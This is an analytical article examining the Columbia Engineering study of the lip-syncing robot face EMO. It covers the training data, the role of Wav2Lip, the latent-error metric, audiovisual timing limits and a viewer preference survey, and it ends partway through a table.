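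Hu and colleagues describe the closure loss as a way to emphasize key frames, such as those for /b/, /p/ and /m/. However, their equation adds up the penalty over all frames and has no term that picks out these sounds. The loss therefore also favors a slightly more closed mouth during an "ah", where closing serves no purpose. This is probably an acceptable tradeoff, since viewers are less likely to notice an "ah" that is a little too narrow than a /b/ that doesn't close.

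Hu and colleagues don't report results for a version of the network without the closure loss, so how much it helps is unknown. The loss also can't correct for a target video in which the lips fail to close. It shapes how the network learns to reproduce recorded positions, and the network has no separate information that the current sound is a /b/.

### Why "language model" is a poor description

Columbia Engineering says the robot learned to produce particular facial appearances through "an approach called a 'vision-to-action' language model (VLA)". In robotics, VLA normally refers to something else, a vision-language-action model.

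*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a vision-language-action model as a system that must take both visual observations and natural-language instructions as input and directly generates control commands for a robot. For example, a person might tell a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf, and the model would generate the movements from the instruction and the camera's view. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, names RT-2 and OpenVLA as examples of these models. RT-2 builds on a model that had already been trained on images and text from the internet.

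EMO's networks meet only part of this definition, because neither the VAE nor the FAT receives any words. The VAE takes in images of one robot's face, and the FAT generates motor commands directly from latent vectors and earlier commands.

Language does enter the system before that point. A user or a chatbot supplies text, which other software turns into speech and then into the target video. The robot mouths the text, but its networks don't interpret it as an instruction. By the time the FAT runs, only the mouth shapes are left. Columbia Engineering says the robot moves its lips without knowing what the audio means.

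The label may come from the FAT being a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. But transformers can process many kinds of sequence, and this one processes lip positions. The Debrief's phrase, "vision-to-action learning model", is more accurate because it leaves out the word "language". "Inverse model" would be more accurate still, since the network works back from a desired face to the command that produces it.

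The lab's later gaze system for the same face uses a language model, Gemma 3, which handles both images and text. The lip system has no equivalent component. In the gaze system, Hu, Lyu and colleagues give Gemma 3 a view of the room and an instruction such as "Notice the man in the white shirt". Gemma 3 picks out the man, other software tracks him, and a separate transformer moves the eyes and neck.

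## What did the robot learn from online videos of people?

EMO learned which motor commands produce which mouth shapes by moving randomly in front of a camera. It couldn't learn which shape goes with which sound this way, because it wasn't speaking. That knowledge came from footage of people. The university says the robot watched hours of YouTube videos, but the paper never mentions YouTube. The only human footage traceable through the published method is about 29 hours of BBC television, which researchers in India and Britain used in 2020 to train Wav2Lip, the neural network that generates EMO's target videos.

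### What the university and the press say

According to Columbia Engineering, the robot first learned to use its face in front of a mirror. It then watched recorded videos of people talking and singing to learn how mouths move with different sounds. After both stages, its AI could turn audio directly into lip movements. The Creative Machines Lab writes more briefly on *hello world_*, a web page about EMO's album, that the robot learned to use its face by observing humans.

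Science News Explores' *Would lip-synching make androids seem less creepy?*, which draws on an interview with Lipson, adds that the YouTube videos were all in English. It also reverses the stages, with the robot watching the videos first and then practicing in a mirror until its expressions matched the human ones. The Independent's *A robot learned to lip sync after watching hours of YouTube videos* merges the stages, describing the robot as practicing its imitation of human lips in the mirror.

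The order changes what the robot would have to do. In the university's version, the robot can explore its own face without a human example. If it instead had to match human expressions in a mirror, it would need a way to compare a human mouth with a silicone one that has a different shape and range of movement. The published method avoids this comparison by drawing the speech movements on the robot's own face.

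None of these accounts names a video or gives an exact number of hours. Nautilus, which follows the paper more closely, mentions recordings of the robot and AI-generated videos of ideal lip movements, but not YouTube.

### What the paper says

Neither Hu and colleagues' paper nor its supplement describes a collection of human videos or a network trained on one. The real and synthesized frames that the team used for training all show EMO. At 30 frames a second, the 5,173 synthesized frames would last just under three minutes.

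The one hint of other data comes in the discussion of foreign languages, where Hu and colleagues say the system can generalize "even if training data primarily consist of English audio". They don't identify this audio, which may simply be the computer-generated English speech they used to make the synthesized videos.

The robot learned from human footage through Wav2Lip. Hu and colleagues don't describe training Wav2Lip themselves, so they presumably used the version its developers released. The paper cites Wav2Lip correctly in the introduction, but where it explains how the team made the target videos, the citation for Wav2Lip leads to a paper on text-to-speech.

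### How Wav2Lip learned to match lips to sound

Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues introduced Wav2Lip in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (2020). Wav2Lip redraws the mouth in a video of a face to match a soundtrack. They intended it for tasks such as dubbing films and translating lectures.

One way to train such a network is to hide the mouth in a real video, have the network redraw it, and compare the result with the original pixel by pixel. But the lips account for less than 4% of the total pixel error, so an earlier network called LipGAN improved the rest of the picture first and began to change the lips only about halfway through training.

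LipGAN also had a second network to judge whether the lips matched the sound, but it was right only about 56% of the time. It processed one frame at a time and learned partly from the flawed pictures LipGAN produced. Prajwal and colleagues argue that it came to respond to those flaws instead of the lips.

They therefore trained a better judge first, using only real videos. It receives five consecutive frames of the lower half of a face, which cover a fifth of a second, and a short piece of sound. In some training examples the sound belongs to those frames, and in others it comes from a different moment. The judge turns the frames into one list of numbers, *v*, and the sound into another, *s*. It then calculates the probability that they match:

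*P* = (*v* · *s*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*s*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths when each list is treated as an arrow in space. None of the numbers is negative, so *P* lies between 0 and 1. If the frames gave the list (3, 4) and the sound gave (4, 3), *P* would be 24/25, or 0.96. With the same frames, a sound that gave (5, 0) would make *P* 15/25, or 0.60.

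The finished judge was right about 91% of the time. Prajwal and colleagues then froze it, so that it could not change any further, and used it to train the generator, the part of Wav2Lip that draws the mouth. The generator receives a picture of the person, the frame it has to complete with the lower half blanked out, and the sound. Training reduces this total:

total loss = 0.90 × pixel error + 0.03 × sync penalty + 0.07 × realism penalty

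The sync penalty is −ln *P*, averaged over the examples. It would be 0.04 for the good match above and 0.51 for the poorer one. The realism penalty comes from another network that learns to tell generated faces from real ones. This penalty helps keep the new mouth from looking blurry.

When Prajwal and colleagues let the judge keep learning from generated faces instead of freezing it, its accuracy fell from 91.6% to 73.6%, and the generator trained with it produced worse lip-sync.

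### Which videos Wav2Lip learned from

Both the judge and the generator learned only from the training portion of the LRS2 dataset. Afouras, Chung and colleagues built LRS2 from BBC programs including *Dragons' Den*, *Top Gear* and *Countryfile*, as they explain in *Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2018). Their software found the faces, matched the subtitles to the speech, corrected any delay between picture and sound, and rejected voice-overs. According to *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2024), the training portion has 45,839 utterances totaling 28 hours, or about two seconds each on average.

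In the Wav2Lip paper, Prajwal and colleagues used YouTube videos only to test the network, not to train it. One test set, LRS3, consists of TED and TEDx talks downloaded from YouTube. They also collected a smaller set of YouTube videos, including dubbed film clips, to see how well the network performed on realistic material.

IIIT Hyderabad's *Accurately Lip-syncing Educational videos*, a demonstration page for Wav2Lip, confirms that the released models were trained on LRS2 and forbids commercial use of them for that reason. A company selling a talking robot head would need another network or separate permission.

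### Putting the words on EMO's face

Wav2Lip can redraw faces that were not in its training data, including computer-generated ones, so Hu and colleagues could give it footage of EMO's random movements and a recording of synthetic speech. Wav2Lip redrew the mouth and left the rest of the face as it was. The resulting target video showed EMO saying words that the physical robot had not yet mouthed.

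This method let the team transfer human lip movements to the robot without writing a rule to convert the width of a person's mouth into a width for EMO's, because the target already has EMO's face. But Wav2Lip has no information about the motors or the skin, so it may draw movements that the robot cannot make.

Wav2Lip's mistakes, such as a small gap between the lips during a /b/, also carry over. Synthetic voices, which EMO uses, were also slightly harder for Wav2Lip than real ones. Prajwal and colleagues asked 14 people to rate how well the lips matched the sound on a scale that went up to 5:

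| Videos that people rated | Average rating for synchronization |
|---|---|
| Original videos, with their own sound | 4.83 |
| Wav2Lip, with speech taken from another video | 4.24 |
| Wav2Lip, for dubbed videos | 4.13 |
| Wav2Lip, with synthetic speech | 3.98 |

These ratings are for videos of people, and Hu and colleagues don't report a similar test of Wav2Lip on EMO's face. Their viewer survey doesn't provide one either, because they made the survey's reference clips with a different program, Heygem.

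### From the word "blue" to moving lips

"Blue" is one of the words EMO mouths in the team's videos. If the word takes 0.4 seconds to say, it lasts 12 frames at 30 frames a second.

A text-to-speech system turns the written word into a sound wave with a /b/, an /l/ and a long /u/. Wav2Lip combines the sound with footage of EMO to generate 12 images of the robot's face. If it works well, the lips are closed for the /b/, then part and stay rounded for the vowel.

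The VAE encodes each picture as a latent vector of 16 numbers, which makes 192 numbers for the whole word. The FAT turns these vectors into a motor command for each frame. Each command has ten numbers, so "blue" requires 120 motor positions. The motors then close the lips for the /b/ and round them for the /u/ while the loudspeaker plays the sound wave from the first step.

| Step | Result | What the software learned from |
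|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech | The sound of "blue" | Usually recordings of people, though Hu and colleagues don't name the system |
| Wav2Lip | A target video of EMO saying "blue" | People on British television, if the team used the released version |
| VAE encoder | 16 numbers for each picture | Real and synthesized pictures of EMO |
| FAT | Motor commands | EMO's own recorded movements |

The first two steps rely on people and the last two on the robot, with some overlap. The synthesized pictures that helped train the VAE and select EMO's speech movements contained lip movements from Wav2Lip, so human speech also influenced the robot's training data.

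The paper's abstract says that the robot infers its lip movements "directly from speech audio", and the university says much the same. That is true of the system as a whole, but Wav2Lip is the only part that uses the audio.

The first step can vary. ChatGPT wrote the test sentences, but the team supplied the song as a finished recording, so there was no text to convert.

### What is in the data archive

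Hu and colleagues published their data in the Dryad repository a week before the paper came out. The archive is 194 megabytes in size and has three main files:

| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 93.7 MB | Camera images of EMO and the matching motor commands |
| Synthesized data | 84.3 MB | Computer-generated videos of EMO lip-syncing |
| Evaluation videos | 16.0 MB | Synthesized videos that the team showed to viewers |

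The archive's description lists no videos of people. According to a note that covers only the file of evaluation videos, they include no human recordings and no "human-derived audiovisual data". This is a little too strong, since software like Wav2Lip can draw a talking mouth only because it learned from recordings of people.

The lab may have used videos of people even though the lip study's data archive contains none. Copyright could prevent the lab from republishing other people's YouTube videos, but it could still have published links to them or measurements from them. For its 2024 study of EMO's smile, the lab archived the facial landmarks it used to train a network to predict human expressions. The lip study's archive lists no equivalent.

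### What "learned from YouTube" could mean

The university may be describing work that the paper leaves out. For example, the lab could have trained Wav2Lip further on YouTube videos, or used them in an earlier version of the system. Lipson directs the lab and is an author of the paper, which is a good reason to take the claim seriously. The articles that repeat it add little evidence, because they rely on the university's announcement or on Lipson.

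The phrase may also have carried over from the smile study, which did use videos of people. Evarts wrote in 2024 that the team played videos of human expressions for the robot to observe frame by frame. Science News' *This robot can tell when you're about to smile* says there were nearly 800 videos. Tomorrow's World Today says they came from YouTube, but it is not entirely reliable, since it gives the robot 24 motors instead of 26. The network that learned from those videos predicts expressions, and the published lip-sync method doesn't include it.

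Or "YouTube" may be shorthand for LRS2, the video dataset used to train Wav2Lip. LRS2 fits much of the public description because it contains many hours of people speaking English. But the footage came from the BBC, it consists of spoken sentences rather than songs, and another team trained Wav2Lip on it years earlier, so EMO itself did not need to watch it.

This last explanation fits the paper best, but it is still a guess about what the university meant. The published evidence supports saying that EMO's lip movements depend on hours of video of people talking and that, as the university says, the robot learned about its own face separately. It doesn't support the stronger claim that EMO itself learned to speak by watching YouTube.

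A list of the videos, with their total length and the name of the network that learned from them, would settle the question. The study's code and trained model, archived separately on Zenodo, may provide part of the answer. A script that processes human videos would support the university's account. Code that loads the standard Wav2Lip file would support the simpler explanation, but wouldn't rule out earlier experiments with YouTube.

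### Would EMO improve by watching more people?

Lipson said of the robot in the university's announcement, "The more it interacts with humans, the better it will get." In The Debrief, he compared it to a child who learns by observing and imitating adults, and said its way of learning lets it keep refining its expressions.

Hu and colleagues describe no step that uses EMO's eye cameras or microphone to improve its lip movements during a conversation. Its networks would therefore be the same after a thousand conversations, unless somebody retrained them.

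More footage of people could help if researchers used it to train a better version of Wav2Lip or a replacement for it. The target videos might then show more natural movements, including for singing. But this would help only with errors that come from the target videos, and not when the lips fail to close because a motor is too slow.

EMO needs more recordings of itself to improve its control of the motors. Hu and colleagues suggest more training data as one possible improvement, and propose a new module that would learn from sound, video and motor commands recorded together. A YouTube video has sound and images but no motor commands for EMO's face.

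In the announcement, Hu said that watching people converse would help the robot go beyond lip-sync and imitate "nuanced facial gestures", and that these would suit the situation better if the system took in more of the conversation. That is plausible for a smile or a raised eyebrow, which depends on what people are saying. The current lip controller has almost no such context, since it looks only one frame ahead. The paper presents robots that become more lifelike through their interactions as something to imagine for the future.

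Hu and colleagues also didn't test how the amount of human video affects the result. To find out, researchers could train versions of the speech network on 3, 30 and 300 hours of footage, leave everything else about EMO unchanged, and ask viewers which lip movements look best.

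## How closely did the lips match their target?

EMO's lips followed their target videos closely. On three test passages, Hu and colleagues found a much smaller mismatch between the robot's face and the computer-generated one than in any of their five comparisons. This shows that the robot copied the videos well, but not whether the videos had the right mouth shapes for the words.

### Turning two pictures into one score

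The study's main score is latent error. EMO performs a passage while a camera films its face. The VAE's encoder then turns each frame of the recording into 16 numbers, *L*, and does the same for the matching frame of the target video, *L*′. For one frame,

latent error = [(*L*′₁ − *L*₁)² + (*L*′₂ − *L*₂)² + … + (*L*′₁₆ − *L*₁₆)²] / 16

The score for a passage is the average over all its frames. Hu and colleagues call this score the mean squared error but don't give the formula, so this description assumes the term's usual meaning.

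An error of zero means the encoder gives the two pictures identical numbers. If each of the 16 numbers is off by 0.1, the error is 0.01, and doubling the mismatch to 0.2 quadruples the error to 0.04.

ChatGPT wrote the three test passages. Hu and colleagues call each one a sentence, although the passages contain two, three and four sentences. In each, a machine talks about itself, as in "My design is to assist and learn, not to feel or be conscious." The passages last 327, 702 and 444 frames, which is 49 seconds in total at 30 frames a second. The researchers don't say whether the synthesized videos that helped train the VAE included these passages. If they did, the test would have been easier.

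### The five comparisons

Three of the comparisons use a different way of choosing the robot's movements:

- The landmark baseline uses the software MediaPipe to trace the lips in each target frame, then picks the stored picture of EMO with the nearest lip outline.
- The amplitude baseline opens the jaw wider as the sound gets louder and moves nothing else.
- Random selection takes commands from EMO's 20,000 recorded examples without regard to the sound or the target.

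The other two comparisons test timing by shifting EMO's performance relative to the target video, one by 0.033 seconds (one frame) and the other by 0.5 seconds (15 frames).

| Mean latent error | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO | 0.0140 | 0.0118 | 0.0136 |
| EMO, shifted by 0.033 seconds | 0.0494 | 0.0563 | 0.0519 |
| EMO, shifted by 0.5 seconds | 0.3606 | 0.3018 | 0.2966 |
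| Landmark baseline | 0.4014 | 0.3711 | 0.3896 |
| Random selection | 0.5366 | 0.5493 | 0.5771 |
| Amplitude baseline | 0.6265 | 0.7637 | 0.8276 |

In the first passage, the landmark baseline's error is about 29 times EMO's (0.4014 / 0.0140), and the amplitude baseline's is 45 times EMO's. The error after a one-frame shift is 3.5 times EMO's.

These ratios exaggerate the mismatches because the score squares every difference. Taking square roots gives a typical difference of 0.12 for EMO and 0.79 for the amplitude baseline, a little under seven times as much. In all three passages, EMO's worst frame has a lower error than the amplitude baseline's best one, so a few bad frames don't explain this large gap.

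The landmark baseline is much less consistent. In the first passage, its error ranges from 0.0109, which is lower than EMO's average, to 1.4756. Hu and colleagues attribute its poor average to details that lip outlines leave out, such as the teeth.

The paper gives the smaller shift as 0.033 seconds in its description of the comparisons and its table of results, but as 0.33 seconds in its discussion. The smaller number must be right, because a shift of 0.33 seconds, or ten frames, would probably have produced an error much closer to that of the half-second shift. Most viewers would miss a delay of 0.033 seconds, but one of 0.33 seconds is long enough to spoil a television program.

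### Why random movements beat a moving jaw

Random commands scored better than the amplitude baseline, even though that baseline moves the jaw with the voice. Hu and colleagues explain that the random commands come from a collection of speech-like movements. These use the whole mouth, so they produce rounded lips, drawn-back corners and other shapes that occur in speech, though at the wrong moments. The amplitude baseline can't produce these shapes.

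The amplitude baseline also has a problem that timing can't explain. When the speaker pauses, the baseline's jaw should close, and a closed mouth should match the target fairly well. Yet the error is at least 0.156 in all 1,473 frames. The most likely reason is that the lips and corners rested some way from the target's position throughout. Hu and colleagues don't say how they chose that resting position. A better one might have lowered the error considerably without changing how the jaw moved.

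A motionless mouth would also score fairly well. If mouth shapes half a second apart are unrelated, the average squared difference between them is twice the variance (the average squared difference between a single shape and the mean shape). The half-second shift gives an error of about 0.36 in the first passage, so the variance should be about 0.18. A robot that held its mouth still in the mean position would therefore have an error of about 0.18, lower than the landmark baseline, random selection and the amplitude baseline.

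This is only an estimate, because Hu and colleagues didn't test a motionless mouth, but it is a good reason not to read much into the order of the weaker methods. Hu and colleagues take the success of random selection as a sign that varied, speech-like movements improve performance over simple rules, but viewers may disagree. When Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own robot, the amplitude baseline again had a higher latent error than random movements, but people rated its lip-sync slightly better. In Hu and colleagues' survey, viewers chose the amplitude baseline more often than the landmark baseline, even though the amplitude baseline had the higher latent error.

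### A faithful copy of what?

The FAT, the network that controls EMO's lips, receives the latent vectors of the target video and moves the lips to match them. Latent error measures how far the result is from those same vectors, so it directly tests whether the controller worked. The test is useful because a real silicone face could easily have failed it, but it does not take the sound into account.

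Suppose Wav2Lip draws a small gap between the lips during a /b/. EMO would have zero latent error for that frame if it copied the gap exactly, and a higher error if it closed its lips properly, even though the /b/ would then look right. The closure loss pushes the controller toward closed lips during training, so it could make EMO's speech look better while increasing its latent error.

The encoder can also hide mistakes. If its 16 numbers don't capture some detail of the mouth, such as a very narrow gap, the controller gets no information about that detail and the score doesn't count errors in it.

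The comparison also puts the baselines at a disadvantage. The amplitude baseline uses only the loudness of the sound, so it has little chance of matching the target closely. The landmark baseline uses the target, but it selects the nearest lip outline rather than the nearest latent vector. It would probably have done much better if Hu and colleagues had scored all the methods by lip outline.

A baseline that chose every command using the latent-vector search from EMO's training would have been more informative. It would have differed from the landmark baseline only in how it described the mouth, and from EMO's full method mainly in lacking the FAT. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of EMO's advantage comes from describing the mouth with 16 numbers and how much comes from the FAT. Hu and colleagues say the FAT made speech substantially more realistic and fluid than in their previous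 work, but none of the five comparisons tests this.

### Could a score use the sound instead?

Some researchers do compare a robot's lips directly with the sound. *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* (2026) reports two such scores, LSE-D and LSE-C. Both use SyncNet, a neural network that, like Wav2Lip's judge, turns video and sound into lists of numbers. LSE-D is the distance between the lists, and LSE-C measures how much better they match at the best timing than at other timings.

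These scores need no target video, so they would avoid EMO's main problem, but they often don't match people's judgments. In *VoiceCraft-Dub* (2025), five people rated the lip-sync of dubbed videos, and most of their ratings stayed above 4, a fairly high mark, even when LSE-D indicated poor lip-sync.

One likely reason, according to *PVSync* (Stephen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), is that lips can move in time with speech while making the wrong shapes. In one of the paper's examples, a generated mouth never closes for the /p/ in "to play it". The paper's method finds the frames for each phoneme and checks whether the lips fit that sound. The researchers asked 180 people to rate videos from 13 talking-head generators, then compared the human ranking of the generators with the automatic rankings. On a scale where 1 means the same order as the human ranking and 0 means no relationship, LSE-C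 scored 0.34 and the phoneme-by-phoneme method scored 0.83.

Latent error has a similar weakness because it is averaged over whole passages. The first test passage contains 14 bilabials. If EMO failed to close its lips for one of them, and this raised the error from 0.014 to 0.050 for three frames, the average for the whole passage would rise only from 0.0140 to 0.0143. Hu and colleagues report the highest error in each passage but not which sound it belongs to.

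A phoneme-by-phoneme score for EMO would be more useful, although a method trained on human faces may not work on a silicone one. Hu and colleagues say there is no established measure of the quality of a robot's lip movements. One possible improvement they list is a training loss that better captures what matters to people.

There is some evidence about the quality of the targets, but it comes from videos of people. Quignon, Chopin and colleagues (2025), in *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation*, compared 17 generators, and Wav2Lip came last on their measure of lip-sync. The measure compares mouth opening with loudness and checks whether the two differ by about as much as they do in real videos. It doesn't test whether the lips are round or closed at the right time. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating Wav2Lip's videos as ideal speech.

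### Why 1,473 frames are not 1,473 tests

Hu and colleagues calculate latent error for each frame and give the number of frames as the sample size, both here and in their test of other languages. But a mouth changes little in the thirtieth of a second between frames. If EMO's lower lip is slightly too high in one frame, it is probably too high in the next, so the second frame adds little new information.

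A standard approximation shows how much this can matter. If the errors in neighboring frames have a correlation of *r*, then *n* frames are worth about

*n* × (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

independent ones. Hu and colleagues don't report the correlation. If it were 0.9, the 327 frames of the first passage would be worth about 17.

This hardly affects the comparison with the amplitude baseline, because the gap is so large, but it matters for small differences, such as the one between EMO's errors of 0.0140 in the first passage and 0.0118 in the second. If every frame were independent, the typical uncertainty in that difference would be about 0.0005, and the second passage would clearly be easier for EMO. With a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty is about 0.0024, larger than the difference of 0.0022.

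More frames from the same three passages wouldn't solve the problem, because the passages have a similar formal style and Hu and colleagues don't report having EMO perform any of them twice. Repeated performances would show how much the result changes when the motors warm up or the skin settles differently.

### Would viewers notice a shift of one frame?

A shift of one frame makes EMO's latent error 3.5 to 4.8 times as high. Hu and colleagues take such effects as evidence that precise timing is crucial, but viewers may not notice a shift that greatly increases the error.

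The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a standard for television. ITU's *Relative timing of sound and vision for broadcasting* (1998) draws on viewing tests in Japan, Switzerland and Australia. It gives these average limits, here converted into frames at EMO's rate of 30 a second:

| | Sound ahead of the picture | Picture ahead of the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers begin to notice | 45 milliseconds (1.4 frames) | 125 milliseconds (3.8 frames) |
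| Viewers no longer find it acceptable | 90 milliseconds (2.7 frames) | 185 milliseconds (5.6 frames) |

A one-frame shift of 33 milliseconds is below all of these limits, so the average viewer probably wouldn't notice it. A half-second shift is far beyond them, yet it produces a lower latent error than the landmark baseline, whose lips are at least roughly in time. As a measure of timing, latent error is therefore very sensitive to small shifts but surprisingly insensitive to large ones.

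The limits also vary with the test and the viewer. *No, There Is No 150 ms Lead of Visual Speech* (Schwartz and Savariaux, 2014) cites an earlier study in which people tolerated speech sounds about 30 milliseconds early or 170 milliseconds late. By that standard, a one-frame delay of the lips is about at the limit for early sound. *Synchrony perception of audiovisual speech is a reliable, yet individual construct* (Gijbels, Lalonde and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 17 adults who heard spoken words in background noise, with the sound either in time with the picture or behind it. The sound delay at which a person judged half of the words to be synchronized ranged from 125 to 378 milliseconds.

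People are less tolerant of early sound than of late sound, and Schwartz and Savariaux suggest that they learn this from ordinary speech. Because of coarticulation, the lip-rounding for an "oo" can be visible 100 to 200 milliseconds before the vowel is audible, while sound rarely comes more than about 40 milliseconds before the matching movement. Robots' lips tend to move late, so the sound comes early, which is the error people notice sooner.

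Hu and colleagues don't say in which direction they shifted EMO's performance, but their numbers still allow a rough estimate of its delay. For small shifts, the mismatch grows in proportion to the delay, and latent error grows with its square. In the first passage, the one-frame shift multiplied the error by 3.53, and so the mismatch by 1.88. If EMO's entire error came from being late by *t* milliseconds, and the shift made it later still, then

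(*t* + 33) / *t* = 1.88

and *t* is about 38 milliseconds. If the shift was in the other direction, *t* is about 12. Some of the error must come from wrong shapes, so the real delay relative to the target is probably smaller. Even 38 milliseconds would be just within the ITU limit for early sound.

However, this is the delay between two videos. Hu and colleagues don't explain how they lined up the recording of EMO with the target. If they matched the start of the movement in each, the score would not include a constant delay between the loudspeaker and the lips. To measure that delay, researchers could record the robot's face and voice together while it says a word such as "papa". Schwartz and Savariaux found that when people say /p/, /b/ or /m/ in the middle of connected speech, the lips begin to open almost exactly when the burst of sound begins. If EMO's lips opened two frames after the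 burst, many viewers would notice, even if its latent error were low.

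## Did viewers find the lip movements realistic?

Viewers preferred EMO's learned lip movements to those produced by two simpler methods, but Hu and colleagues didn't ask whether any of the movements looked realistic. In an online survey, 1,300 people watched the robot speak the same words using each method and chose one. The learned method received 62.5% of the votes. Nobody compared EMO with a human speaker or rated how eerie it looked, so no measurement supports the idea that it is close to crossing the uncanny valley.

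### How the survey worked

Hu and colleagues cut the three passages from their latent-error test into 13 clips of 2 to 7 seconds. Each clip played five times in a row, which gave viewers 10 to 35 seconds to compare the mouths. The robot's head was at about 30 degrees to the camera to make it easier to see the lips and jaw move in three dimensions.

The viewers came from Amazon's crowd-work service, and each saw four videos at once. The top one was a reference video of EMO's face, which the lip-sync program Heygem had generated from the audio. The three below it showed the real robot performing the clip with EMO's learned method, with the amplitude baseline (a jaw that opens wider as the sound gets louder), and with the landmark baseline (the stored picture with the nearest lip outline). Viewers could replay the videos before choosing one of the three performances. A hundred people judged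 each clip, and nobody took part twice.

| Method | Votes | Share | Lowest and highest share in any clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMO's learned method | 812 | 62.5% | 54% and 72% |
| Amplitude baseline | 301 | 23.2% | 18% and 35% |
| Landmark baseline | 187 | 14.4% | 8% and 21% |

If everyone had guessed, each method would have received about 433 votes, or a third. Hu and colleagues compared the real counts with this even split in a chi-square test, which squares each difference and divides it by the expected count:

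(812 − 433.3)² / 433.3 + (301 − 433.3)² / 433.3 + (187 − 433.3)² / 433.3 = 511.3

Guessing would produce a total above 18.4 less than once in 10,000 surveys. EMO's method also beat each baseline when compared separately (P < 0.0001 for both). The overall effect size, Cohen's *w*, was 0.63, and researchers usually call anything above 0.5 large.

These statistics are sounder than the ones for latent error because 1,300 people each voted once, giving 1,300 separate judgments. The 62.5% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, but this accounts only for which viewers were sampled. They all judged the same 13 recordings of formal sentences, so EMO might do better or worse with a joke or an argument.

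### Which question did the viewers answer?

Hu and colleagues describe the annotators' task in two ways. In the text of their supplement, annotators had to pick the video whose lip motion was closest to the reference in quality and timing. According to a screenshot's caption, they were asked on screen which version's lip-sync matched the audio most accurately.

Viewers could match a video to the reference with the sound off, but they would then reward a robot for copying Heygem's mistakes. Judging how well the lips matched the audio is a different task, and it doesn't require the reference. Since the reference was at the top of the screen, many viewers probably did a little of both.

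The researchers included a reference because non-experts judging a robot's face interpreted the task inconsistently without one. They call it a consistent benchmark, not a perfect standard. The reference was generated with Heygem rather than Wav2Lip, so EMO's method couldn't win just by reproducing its own target video. But people who talk to a robot don't see an ideal version of its face for comparison, so the survey doesn't show how EMO's lips would look to them.

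With either question, annotators who found all three videos unconvincing still had to pick one, and their votes counted as much as those of people who found EMO lifelike. The alternatives were also weak. Hu and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and say they wanted to know whether their method was "a step in the right direction", not to prove that it had reached a certain level of realism. The survey is good evidence that the method was such a step.

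The Columbia paper is wrong that no earlier research on robot lip motion reported human studies. In 2012, Ishi and colleagues had viewers judge the naturalness of an android's lips, and the viewers found them more natural when the android also stretched the corners of its mouth. The Columbia paper cites related work by Ishi's team from the same year.

Other researchers have asked about realism more directly. Zhang and colleagues had 50 people rate 20 clips of their robot Morpheus against human recordings on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 7.6. That scale combined naturalness with the clarity of the emotion, so we can't tell much from the score about the lips alone. In the user study in *SingingBot* (2026), about a robot face that sings, participants watched seven-second clips and rated each one separately for realism, emotion and the match between lips and sound. Separate ratings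 like these could have shown whether viewers thought EMO's lips fitted the words even if the face around them looked lifeless.

### Why did a moving jaw beat the landmark baseline?

The amplitude baseline beat the landmark baseline by 301 votes to 187, although its latent error was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high. It led in 12 of the 13 clips and tied in the other, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

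One likely reason is that latent error scores each frame separately, so it doesn't measure jerkiness. Suppose one of the 16 numbers describing the mouth is 0.1 too high in every frame. Its squared error is 0.01. If the number is instead 0.1 too high in one frame and 0.1 too low in the next, the squared error is the same, but the lips tremble. The landmark baseline is prone to such jumps because it picks each picture separately. A jaw that follows the loudness of the voice probably moves more smoothly, and it keeps roughly in time with the speech.

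The size of the movements may also matter. *On the Role of Lip Articulation in Visual Speech Perception* (2022) tested exaggerated and dampened lip motion, both as moving landmarks and on photorealistic faces. Viewers consistently preferred the exaggerated version. This preference may have helped the amplitude baseline if it opened the mouth wider than the landmark baseline did, but Hu and colleagues don't report how wide each method opened it.

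Scores don't always match viewers' preferences for on-screen faces either. *Beyond Lip Sync* (2026) tested eight animation systems, and the one that did best on two pixel-by-pixel measures received few votes because people preferred a sharp, detailed mouth to an averaged one.

### Why did men and women vote differently?

Men chose EMO's method much more often than women did. Hu and colleagues give the counts but don't discuss the difference:

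| Method | Women (703) | Men (595) |
|---|---|---|
| EMO's learned method | 384 (55%) | 426 (72%) |
| Amplitude baseline | 183 (26%) | 118 (20%) |
| Landmark baseline | 136 (19%) | 51 (9%) |

Two annotators gave their gender as "other", and both chose EMO's method. The 17-point gap between men and women is more than six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Careless voting could explain the gap between women and men. If some annotators clicked at random, their votes would be spread evenly over the three videos. If nobody who watched carefully chose the landmark baseline, the 136 women who chose it would be a third of the women who clicked at random. That would mean 408 women clicked at random and 295 voted carefully, of whom 248 (84%) would have chosen EMO's method. The same calculation for men leaves 442 careful voters, of whom 375 (85%) would have chosen EMO's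 method, so the gap almost disappears.

This assumption is extreme, because some careful viewers probably did prefer the landmark baseline. Even if it were true, it wouldn't prove that women paid less attention, since people who rush through a survey may also select their gender carelessly. But Hu and colleagues don't mention any attention checks, so some viewers may have clicked at random. If many did, the survey understates how clearly careful viewers preferred EMO's method.

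Hu and colleagues don't say whether they shuffled the positions of the three videos. If EMO's method was always on the left, for example, people who tend to click on the left would have inflated its share. The *SingingBot* study varied the order of the methods and didn't let participants continue until they had watched the whole clip.

The annotators' ages are a clearer weakness. Hu and colleagues describe the age groups as balanced, but 1,279 of the 1,300 annotators were 45 or younger, and only two were over 60. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence about older people, even though the researchers suggest elder care as a use for such robots.

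### Did some sounds give EMO a bigger advantage?

Hu and colleagues think viewers found EMO's lip movements realistic. Their method averaged 67.6% of the votes on five clips rich in lip closures and rounded vowels, and 57.4% on five clips featuring open vowels and fricatives such as /s/ and /v/. They conclude that the method helps most when the lips need precise shapes and timing.

However, their own descriptions of the clips don't support this division. Clips with the same main sounds appear in both groups:

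| Clip | Main sounds listed | Votes for EMO's method | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bilabials, /f/ and /v/, rounded vowels | 55% | Fricatives and open vowels |
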